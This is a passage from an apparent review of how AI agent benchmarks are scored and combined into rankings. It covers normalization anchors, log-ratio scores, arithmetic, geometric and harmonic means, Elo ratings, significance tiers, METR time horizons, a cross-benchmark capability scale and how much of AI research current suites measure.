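Updating the reference would keep a score of 1 equal to the best known result, but it would also lower the scores of earlier agents. *AI Research Preference Models* keeps the reference from AIRS-Bench's release. This makes results from different dates easier to compare, although 1 no longer means the best known result on every task. Dong and colleagues propose publishing a date with each anchor. For running times, they also remeasure the baseline and reference on the machine that runs the agent's code, so a faster machine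 does not raise the score.

A reference that barely beats the baseline can be even more misleading than an old one. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on speeding up software, the human expert made one program only 1.001 times as fast. Without a limit, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693, on that task. Dong and colleagues calculate that the task would account for a third of the total score. The limit of 3 prevents this, and they would also exclude tasks where the reference gains so little.

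The limit can hide large differences between agents when the reference is weak. On a Terminal-Bench task about portfolio optimization, the reference was about 1.3 times as fast as the baseline, while Claude Opus 5 was typically 10.9 times as fast. The limit would reduce the model's log-ratio from about 9 to 3, the same score that an agent with a speedup of only 2.2 would get. Dong and colleagues recommend replacing the reference when many runs hit the limit.

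MLS-Bench has a related problem when its baselines are close together. Suppose the worst baseline has an accuracy of 0.89 and the best 0.90. An agent with an accuracy of 0.891 would score 0.26, more than halfway to the best baseline's score of 0.5. On a test with 1,000 questions, that agent would have answered one more question correctly than the worst baseline. Averaging over several seeds helps, but a small remaining error can still change the score substantially.

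### When a new agent changes old scores

AIRS-Bench sets its lower anchor for each task at the worst score among the agents tested, so the anchor depends on which agents are included. Suppose agent A scores 0.90 on SVAMP and agent B scores 0.80, while B leads A by 0.29 normalized points on a second task. If a new agent then scores 0.10 on SVAMP, its score becomes the worst result and lowers the anchor for that task.

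| | Worst score 0.50 | Worst score 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A on SVAMP (accuracy 0.90) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Agent B on SVAMP (accuracy 0.80) | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| A's lead on SVAMP | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| B's lead on the second task | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Higher average over both tasks | A, by 0.02 | B, by 0.02 |

Both agents' scores on SVAMP rise, but B overtakes A on average, although neither agent has changed. The reason is that A's lead on SVAMP equals

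log(B's distance / A's distance) / log(worst distance / reference distance),

where each distance is to a perfect score. A worse worst run makes the denominator larger, which shrinks every lead on the task and gives the task less influence on the average. A straight line with the same anchors would be even more sensitive, because A's lead would fall by almost half, from 0.23 to 0.12. Repeating the original agents' runs could have the same effect, since more runs bring more chances of a very bad one.

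This also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. The best agent in the original AIRS-Bench experiments averaged 0.40. The starting agent in *AI Research Preference Models* uses a newer language model and averages 0.684. Much of the difference probably reflects real improvement, but the two averages are on the same scale only if both were calculated with the same worst scores.

Fixing the lower anchor in advance would solve the problem. The SVAMP task file already has a field for an estimated worst score, set to 0. With that anchor, an accuracy of 0.90 would always score 0.81. Error metrics often have no natural worst value, but the result of a simple method, such as always predicting the average, could be the anchor instead.

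Percentile scores depend on which agents took part, because they rank each run among all the others. On ALE-Bench, Dong and colleagues found that adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of pairs. The other scales in the table above do not depend on which agents took part, because their anchors come from human results or chosen solutions.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

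Averaging treats a gain of 0.1 as equally valuable anywhere on the scale and on any task. The table below gives the scores for four accuracies, with 0.50 as the lower anchor, 0.942 as the reference and 1 as perfect.

| Accuracy | Straight line | AIRS-Bench | MLS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.942 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 0.71 |

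An improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 counts for more than one from 0.90 to 0.97 on the straight line, but for less on the two curves. Someone who values every correct answer equally would prefer the straight line. The curves are more plausible for measuring how hard an improvement was to achieve, since the last few errors are often the hardest to remove.

But the logarithm can also exaggerate small differences near a perfect score. On SVAMP's 300 questions, going from two mistakes to one adds 0.32 to an AIRS-Bench score, the same as going from 60 to 30, so one lucky answer could count as much as a change that fixed 30 mistakes.

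The choice of curve also affects which tasks look hard. Lupidi and colleagues calculated every task's average score twice, once with the logarithm and once with a straight line.

| AIRS-Bench task | Average with logarithm | Rank among 20 tasks | Average with straight line | Rank among 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentence pairs (SICK), accuracy | 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 | 6 |
| Predicting a property of molecules (R2 in QM9), error | 0.32 | 5 | 0.68 | 1 |
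| Forecasting web traffic, error | 0.07 | 16 | 0.37 | 9 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP), accuracy | 0.01 | 18 | 0.03 | 18 |

The average score over all agents and tasks is 0.21 with the logarithm and 0.33 with the straight line. Scores based on error metrics change most, probably because an error can be arbitrarily large. If the worst run has an error of 1,000, the reference has 1 and the agent has 10, the agent scores 0.99 with the straight line and 0.67 with the logarithm, although its error is ten times the reference's.

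Dong and colleagues' second requirement rests on a similar judgment, because it gives every doubling of speed the same credit. But if a job takes 100 hours, the first doubling saves 50 hours and the second doubling saves only 25, and the second may also be much harder to find. The history of published results could help test such assumptions, because two steps that represent equal progress should have taken researchers roughly the same amount of work.

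### Human working time

METR measures that work directly, by asking how long a task takes a person. Its time horizons are like AISI's, but usually for tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time instead of 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the method starts with an estimate of how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. The curve has the form

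chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 50% of 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would therefore be only 10 hours.

Hours are easy to understand, and the same unit applies to fixing software and training a model. No human score caps the scale, and because METR fits each agent's curve separately, testing a new agent does not change the others' horizons. But METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing much better than a task requires.

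The scale also needs tasks long enough that the best agents fail some of them. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1 of its task suite in January, it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in return for better tasks. But the newest models still failed few of them, and METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If an agent completes almost every task, evaluators can tell that its horizon is long but can't tell how long.

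METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

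The main statistical criticism is that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption by reanalyzing the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

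This matters most for the early part of the trend, when models' horizons were measured in minutes and may have grown quickly partly because the next tasks were hardly any harder. Today's best models are well past that range, so the objection is weaker for them if the straight line continues up to tasks that take a week or more. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

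Fithian's curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line. But part of his method uses which AI systems solved a task to estimate its difficulty, so testing more systems could change the estimates for systems already tested. METR's simpler curve avoids this by basing difficulty only on how long tasks take humans.

Those human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and leaves out those who failed. Where nobody succeeded, it uses a rougher estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either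 direction, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, without changing the doubling time. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. But ErnestScribbler could not test what would happen if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would be shorter than a typical expert's, so the horizons of the newest models would be too low and progress would look slower than it was.

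The November update also covered work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A judgment task that takes a person an hour thus seems harder for current models than an hour-long programming task with a checkable result. If a suite contains mostly checkable tasks, a horizon of one week does not mean the agent can do every week-long part of a researcher's job.

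## Combining task scores into a ranking

A benchmark needs a rule for turning agents' task scores into a ranking. It can average the scores, count how many tasks each agent passes, or count how often each agent beats the others. Different rules can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, even when nobody disputes any individual score.

Suppose three tasks each ask an agent to speed up a program. In each task, the starting program has a speedup of 1 and the reference solution has one of 2. Agent A makes the first program eight times as fast and fails to improve the other two. Agent B doubles the speed of two programs and makes the third 1.5 times as fast.

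| Rule | Agent A (8, 1, 1) | Agent B (2, 2, 1.5) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the speedups | 3.33 | 1.83 | A |
| Geometric mean of the speedups | 2.00 | 1.82 | A |
| Mean log-ratio | 1.00 | 0.86 | A |
| Harmonic mean of the speedups | 1.41 | 1.80 | B |
| Mean log-ratio, capped at the reference | 0.33 | 0.86 | B |
| Pass rate (tasks that reach the reference) | 33% | 67% | B |
| Tasks won against the other agent | 1 | 2 | B |

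The log-ratio scores the baseline 0 and the reference 1, so each doubling of speed adds one point. A's eightfold speedup is three doublings, so its average is (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1. B's average is (1 + 1 + 0.58) / 3, or about 0.86. A would fall behind B if its speedup on the first program were below 6, the product of B's three speedups.

Either agent could reasonably be ranked first. Someone looking for one large improvement would prefer A, while someone who has to run all three programs would prefer B. If each program originally took an hour, running all three would now take about two hours and eight minutes with A's versions and an hour and 40 minutes with B's.

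### Three kinds of mean

The arithmetic mean gives the same credit for an extra point on any task. It discards the spread of the scores, so one very good result can make up for several failures. The geometric mean multiplies the results instead of adding them:

geometric mean = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Doubling any one result then has the same effect, whether the result was large or small. The mean log-ratio in the example is the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, so A's geometric mean of 2.00 is one doubling. The harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/*x*, gives more weight to the slowest results and limits the benefit of a very fast one.

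Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the choice of mean should depend on what the user wants to improve. If total running time matters, the right summary is a harmonic mean of the speedups, weighted by each program's original running time. If a given percentage improvement is equally valuable on every task, the right summary is the geometric mean. The means can differ widely when results are uneven. For example, if one task speeds up tenfold and another doesn't change, the arithmetic mean is 5.5, the geometric mean about 3.2 and the harmonic mean 1.8.

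The arithmetic mean of ratios also has the problem that it depends on the baseline. Relative to B, agent A's speeds are 4, 0.5 and 0.67, an average of 1.72, so A looks 72% faster. Relative to A, agent B's speeds are 0.25, 2 and 1.5, an average of 1.25, so B looks 25% faster. The geometric mean puts A 10% ahead whichever agent is the baseline.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. A benchmark that gives failed runs a score of zero would therefore rate an agent that failed once the same as one that failed every time. Changing one of ten equal scores to zero lowers the arithmetic mean by only 10%.

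### Pass rates and Elo ratings

A pass rate measures the share of tasks on which an agent reaches a threshold, but not how far each result is from it. In the example, A's eightfold speedup counts the same as a twofold one, and B's speedup of 1.5 counts the same as no improvement. A pass rate is easy to understand, though, and one extreme result can't dominate it.

An Elo rating, which comes from chess, depends on which agents beat which others. Lupidi and colleagues treat each comparison of two agents on an AIRS-Bench task as a game, which the better score wins. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *a* a strength θₐ such that

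chance that *a* beats *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_b − θ_a)).

The fit chooses the strengths that best explain the observed wins. The last step converts them to the familiar scale:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × (θ − average θ).

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Agent B wins two of the three tasks, so its odds against A are two to one and its lead is 120 points. The lead would be the same whether A's best speedup were 2.1 or 800.

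This method uses only which of two raw scores on the same task is better, so it needs no shared scale, and the choice of normalization formula can't affect the result. But ignoring the size of each win can produce the wrong order. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot control programs and other policies, gives an example with scores between 0 and 1. One policy scores 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The first wins 70% of their comparisons and gets the higher rating, although its average is 0.70 and the other's is 0.85. More data doesn't correct this order and only reduces the estimated uncertainty about it.

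Counting wins can also produce cycles. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models by accuracy, speed and length of answer, treating each measure as a voter. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. *Beyond Arrow* reports such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the three models equal strengths, hiding the cycle.

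Adding a competitor can also change the order of the others. On history questions, adding Llama-2 to a ranking by average position moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's results had changed. The same can happen with Elo ratings. When every pair of agents plays equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins, and one existing agent may beat the new agent more often than another does.

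The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such defect is unavoidable. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent order, follow unanimous preferences, compare each pair of candidates independently of the others, and prevent a single voter from deciding everything. Some patterns of results don't cause this problem, though, and Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking for them before ranking.

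A rule based on wins is, however, harder to manipulate. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard used the arithmetic mean and 22 if it used the average share of competitors beaten. Training on a task can raise a model's score there far above the leader's, but the model's share of competitors beaten can't be much higher than that of a leader that already beats almost every model.

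### AIRS-Bench by three measures

Lupidi and colleagues report the average normalized score, the Elo rating and the share of valid submissions. The table shows the eight agents that could revise their work.

| Agent | Normalized score | Elo rating | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, greedy | 0.402 | 1122 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20b, greedy | 0.400 | 1116 | 84% |
| o3-mini, greedy | 0.391 | 1146 | 86% |
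| GPT-4o, greedy | 0.309 | 1052 | 78% |
| CWM, ReAct | 0.302 | 1076 | 91% |
| CWM, greedy | 0.287 | 1036 | 73% |
| Devstral, greedy | 0.179 | 908 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 0.178 | 978 | 80% |

CWM with ReAct ranks first on valid submissions, fourth on Elo and fifth on normalized score. It usually produces a valid submission, but other agents' solutions score higher. The top three agents on normalized score change order on both other measures, so their ranking is not very meaningful.

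Across all 14 agents, normalized score has a rank correlation of 0.96 with Elo and 0.89 with the valid-submission rate. Elo has a higher correlation with the valid-submission rate, at 0.96, probably because a poor valid solution still beats a failed one in a pairwise comparison, whereas the worst valid solution and a failure both have a normalized score of zero. This would explain why Devstral, which fails half the time, is slightly ahead of GPT-4o with ReAct on normalized score but 70 points behind on Elo.

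Lupidi and colleagues also enter the published human results as a fifteenth player, with a rating of 1674. This is 528 points above the best agent, which means the human result has a 95% chance of winning on a given task. The rating doesn't show how much the agents lose by, but the normalized scores do. The best agent averages 0.40 on a scale where the human result is 1.

### Why the best human methods average 42.6 on MLS-Bench

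MLS-Bench (Lyu et al.) combines the metrics within each setting using a weighted arithmetic mean, and the settings within each task using a geometric mean. It then takes the arithmetic mean over the tasks in each area, and finally over the 12 areas.

The best baseline on each metric scores 50, but the best human method averages only 42.6 because one method is rarely the best on every metric. Suppose a task has two settings. One human method scores 50 on the first and 30 on the second, and another scores 30 and 50. Each has a geometric mean of about 39, so the best human score for the task is 39, even though a human method reached 50 in each setting. A baseline that reaches a metric's theoretical limit scores 100 on it, which raises the human average.

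The human average also combines different methods across tasks, because Lyu and colleagues take the best baseline for each task. It is still the right comparison for agents, since the scoring treats both the same way. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 36.0 is 85% of the human average, whereas comparing it with 50 instead would give 72%.

The geometric mean prevents a method from making up for failure in one setting with success in another. A method that scores 50 in two settings and 0 in the third scores 0 on the task, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 33. This suits a benchmark meant to find methods that work generally, but it also means that a method that scores 0 in one setting gets the same task score as a method that scores 0 in all of them.

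### Grouping agents into tiers

A ranking gives every agent its own place, even when adjacent agents' scores differ too little to mean anything. Dong and colleagues instead group agents into tiers.

A permutation test compares each pair of agents by their average difference in task score, divided by its standard error. It shuffles the agents' labels within each task many times and records the largest value among all pairs after each shuffle. A pair differs significantly if its actual value exceeds almost all of these recorded values. Once the test has confirmed the clearest differences, it repeats the comparison for the remaining pairs. The top agent starts the first tier, and the first agent that is significantly worse starts the next. This procedure keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

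On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, the top ten agents formed a single tier in September 2026. Their scores spanned 3.6 percentage points, but the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when it is about 6.3 points. Two years earlier, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The top ten also formed one tier on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and they formed two on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark.

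Grading errors make the exact order of agents even less informative. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions. Correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighboring agents whose scores had differed, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random.

Agents in the same tier may still differ in quality, and a larger suite might separate them. The last agent in one tier and the first in the next may also be almost equally good, because the procedure compares both with the leader.

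### Re-scoring the same runs

Dong and colleagues then tested whether a different score could separate agents that looked tied. They scored published runs from five benchmarks in three ways: pass or fail, partial credit capped at a reference, and graded credit that continues above the reference. The graded score is usually the clipped log-ratio. The table shows how many tiers the top ten agents (all seven models for SWE-fficiency) formed under each rule.

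| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Official score | Pass or fail | Capped credit | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 48% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune | 71% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 4% | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not available |
| MLE-bench | 11% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

ALE-Bench gives the clearest evidence for graded credit. When models were scored pass/fail against the median human contestant, five passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten fell into a single tier. Graded credit restored the three tiers of the official score, but partial credit for results below the median contestant's did not help.

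A pass mark can separate only models that score near it, so raising it to the contest winner's score was a poor substitute. The higher mark split the top ten models released after 2025 into two tiers, but 89% of earlier models got zero on every contest.

The results also depended on how the graded score was scaled. With linear scaling, a few contests dominated the total and the top ten fell into a single tier, whereas with the log-ratio, the top 5% of contests supplied only 11% of the total. Linear scaling would have the same effect in the two-agent example, giving A a score of 7 on the first program and an average of 2.33, compared with B's 0.83.

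SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, which gives failed tasks so much weight that they hide differences between models on the rest. All three alternatives separated the models better, and capped credit did best. On AlgoTune, a benchmark on speeding up numerical programs, graded credit added one tier but still separated the top five only weakly. On METR's tasks, few runs beat the human result, so there was little extra information to recover. The published scores also stopped at the human result, so Dong and colleagues could not test graded credit there.

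MLE-bench gave a negative result. Medals already separated its top ten into four tiers, and graded credit reduced them to three. Dong and colleagues also calculated a saturation index,

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = *n*^(1/4) × gap / spread.

Here *n* is the number of tasks, the gap is the average difference between the first and fifth models, and the spread is the standard deviation of that difference across tasks. An index near 0 means clear separation, and one near 1 means the top five are within noise of each other. On MLE-bench, the index rose from 0.10 with medals to 0.73 with graded credit. Some Kaggle metrics produce extreme values, which add noise to a graded score, while a medal threshold filters them out.

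More tiers don't necessarily make the order more accurate, either. For the newer ALE-Bench models, Dong and colleagues compared each rule's ranking with the contest ratings the models would have earned among humans. Graded credit matched those ratings slightly better than pass or fail did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The study shows that graded credit can recover differences that a pass mark hides, mainly when many runs beat the reference, but not that every benchmark should switch to it.

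A small experiment on Terminal-Bench supports the narrower conclusion. Dong and colleagues ran four models three times on each of 13 tasks whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, and then discard it. Sixty-nine percent of the passing runs beat the reference solution. Scoring by the measured quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, while scoring by pass or fail separated three.

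### When the scores change but the order does not

A new scoring rule can change every agent's score without changing which agent ranks first. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks. Three of these benchmarks keep the results of several separate checks on each task, so *Messier* could re-score the same runs under different rules.

| Benchmark | Agents | All checks must pass | Average share of checks passed | At least half must pass | Rank correlation |
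|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 5 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

The rank correlation compares the order of the agents under the first two rules. On HarveyAI-Lab, which has about 60 checks per task, agents appear able to do almost nothing under the strict rule, while partial credit shows that they meet nearly a third of the requirements. The two rules still rank the agents in almost the same order. With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 results when the strict rule ties two agents that partial credit separates and the rest of the order matches.

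These results don't contradict the two-agent example, because under all three rules a run earns no further credit once it passes every check, so an agent like A gains nothing from a result far above the reference. Krsteski and colleagues also caution that each comparison includes few agents, and none of the three benchmarks tests machine-learning research. Still, changing the rule seems more likely to reverse a ranking when agents have very different strengths than when one is better at most things.

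### Weights, overlapping tasks and small suites

An average over tasks always gives each task a weight, even when the benchmark doesn't specify weights. Each of the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench counts for 5% of the average. Five of them are about molecules or proteins and only one is about mathematics, so molecules and proteins have five times the influence of mathematics. If each of the seven subject categories counted equally instead, the mathematics task would count for 14% and each molecule or protein task for about 3%.

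MLS-Bench weights its 12 areas equally, although the language model area has 18 tasks and trustworthy learning has eight. Each trustworthy learning task therefore counts more than twice as much as each language model task. Weighting every task equally would change the leading models' scores only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 would average 36.4 instead of the published 36.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would average 35.2 instead of 34.9.

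Overlapping tasks give extra weight to one skill. AIRS-Bench has two tasks from the SICK dataset, and the best agent solved both by fine-tuning and combining similar language models. An agent that is good at this gets credit twice. Overlap also makes a suite less informative than its size suggests. If the difference between two agents has a correlation of *r* between any two tasks, then *n* tasks provide as much information about their average difference as

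*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent tasks. With 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, that is only about four.

Very small suites may be unable to establish any ranking. Suppose two agents each have one score per task on five tasks, and one of them wins all five. If they were equally good, one or the other would still win all five in 2 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, or 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With seven tasks the figure falls to 1.6%, but a single loss would raise it to 12.5% if the test counted only wins and ignored their margins.

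Combining quality with cost also requires a weight, and the choice of weight can greatly change the ranking. Dong and colleagues tried a combined score on ALE-Bench. When they raised the weight of cost relative to quality from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighboring pairs changed order. They recommend reporting cost separately.

### One ability scale for many benchmarks

Agents often can't be compared directly because they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. Their method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. It predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

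score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In the published fit, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o has 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, they should score 79% and 39%.

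Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations, so most pairs of models did not take all the same tests. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its α to 1. The current index from the research organization Epoch AI uses the same approach with 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. It now also includes Bayesian modeling, which the *Methodology* describes as a way to account for uncertainty.

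The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and there is fairly good evidence that this is approximately true. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as between those in the same subject (0.79). Krsteski and colleagues fitted a similar statistical model to the individual tasks in their collection, and the resulting ranking of 74 AI models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. But some of this agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones, which tend to be better at everything, so it is weaker evidence that one number can rank two leading models released in the same month.

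The exceptions are also systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on software repair and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which Greg Burnham found a second dimension in the scores, strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness". When each model has a single score, such differences show up as prediction errors.

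Like a simple average, the fitted scale depends on which tests it includes. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its weight in the fit would roughly double without any new data. The estimated difficulty of very new benchmarks is also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have yet scored well on them.

The scale is also limited for research agents because it rates models, and many of the scores it is based on come from different scaffolds. Krsteski and colleagues use the best scaffold for each model on each benchmark. Such a rating can help predict which model will make a good agent, but it can't rank complete agents when the scaffold affects scores as much as it did for GPT-4o on MLE-bench.

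### When to report a profile

If one agent scores at least as high as another in every area, no choice of weights can reverse their order, so a single ranking of the two is safe. In MLS-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's final submissions outscored Qwen 3.6 Plus's in all 12 areas. Claude Opus 4.6's average was 13 points higher than Qwen's, but Qwen beat Claude on language models and trustworthy learning, so giving those two areas enough weight would put Qwen ahead.

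Separate scores for each area are more useful when the leaders have different strengths. In MLS-Bench, Claude and Gemini each outscored the other in six of the twelve areas.

| Area | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best human methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 35.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| Robotics | 45.6 | 31.9 | 41.7 |
| Optimization and theory | 50.1 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| Structured and causal reasoning | 39.9 | 25.8 | 47.6 |
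| Trustworthy learning | 27.6 | 33.5 | 45.6 |
| Average of all 12 areas | 36.0 | 34.9 | 42.6 |

Claude leads Gemini by 1.1 points overall, but Gemini is almost nine points ahead on language models. If language models made up more than about 19% of the average, instead of 8%, Gemini would lead. The overall order is therefore of little use to a laboratory that mostly trains language models. The averages also don't show that agents have already overtaken the best human baselines in some areas, such as optimization.

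The same applies when reasonable rules rank agents differently, as they do for A and B. Reporting the pass rate, the graded score and the individual results would show that A had one outstanding success and B was more consistent. If cost or reliability matters to the user, it needs its own column.

Each area score in an MLS-Bench profile rests on only eight to 18 tasks, so small differences within an area are even less reliable than differences between overall averages. With 12 areas, some large gaps will also arise by chance. Area scores therefore need error bars or tiers too, and benchmark designers should choose the areas before seeing the results.

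## What an aggregate score says about research ability

Three assumptions must hold for a high average on a suite of research tasks to show that an agent can do AI research. The tasks must cover the work that researchers do, the scores must carry over to tasks outside the suite, and success under the benchmark's limits must predict success without them. A weakness in any of these assumptions reduces the score's validity, which is the degree to which the score supports a conclusion.

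Evidence for one assumption does little to support the others. An agent that improves 20 image classifiers might do equally well on 20 new ones and still be unable to choose a research question or notice a flaw in its own experiment. A benchmark can also make an agent seem more capable than it is by supplying the question, the data and the metric, or less capable by setting a short time limit.

### How much of the work the tasks cover

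Checking coverage requires a list of the tasks that make up AI R&D. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. It is named after O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs that economists use to track automation. The O\*NET job closest to AI researcher has only 15 tasks, all very broad, and Epoch's are much narrower. For example, Epoch's category for running AI systems includes monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy and keeping a public service stable.

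Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Meaningful help, while a person does most of the work |
| 3 | Large parts of the task under close human direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a broad request, under human supervision |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

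Suites such as AIRS-Bench and MLS-Bench cover only part of this work. Each task supplies a problem and a metric, and the agent works on one task at a time. None tests whether an agent can keep a cluster running or decide which of several projects deserves more compute. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the average more precise without widening its coverage. Epoch AI makes a similar criticism of METR's time horizons, arguing that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects with no clear criterion for success.

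Epoch's list has its own weaknesses, since it comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and the ratings are subjective. Some of the tasks may also become unnecessary. AI systems might not need to write summary memos for one another, for instance, and they might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research.

Gaps in coverage can matter a great deal for the pace of research. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

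1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan apply to AI progress in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. If AI does half the work 100 times as fast, the whole process is 1.98 times as fast. Making AI another ten times faster would raise this to just under 2, but applying the original hundredfold speedup to 90% of the work would raise it to 9.2. A benchmark average provides some information about *s*, the speedup on the work AI does, but very little about *p*, the share of the work it does.

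Anthropic has estimated something close to *p*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and its definition of leading is almost the same as Epoch's rating of 4. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other 74% would increase the speedup. The 26% figure relies partly on Claude's ratings of its own work, so errors in those ratings could affect it.

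### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI measures agents on tasks that its researchers actually delegate, which are less artificial than benchmark tasks. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success means that the agent finished without human intervention, and the hours are estimates of how long a person would need.

| Delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
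|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

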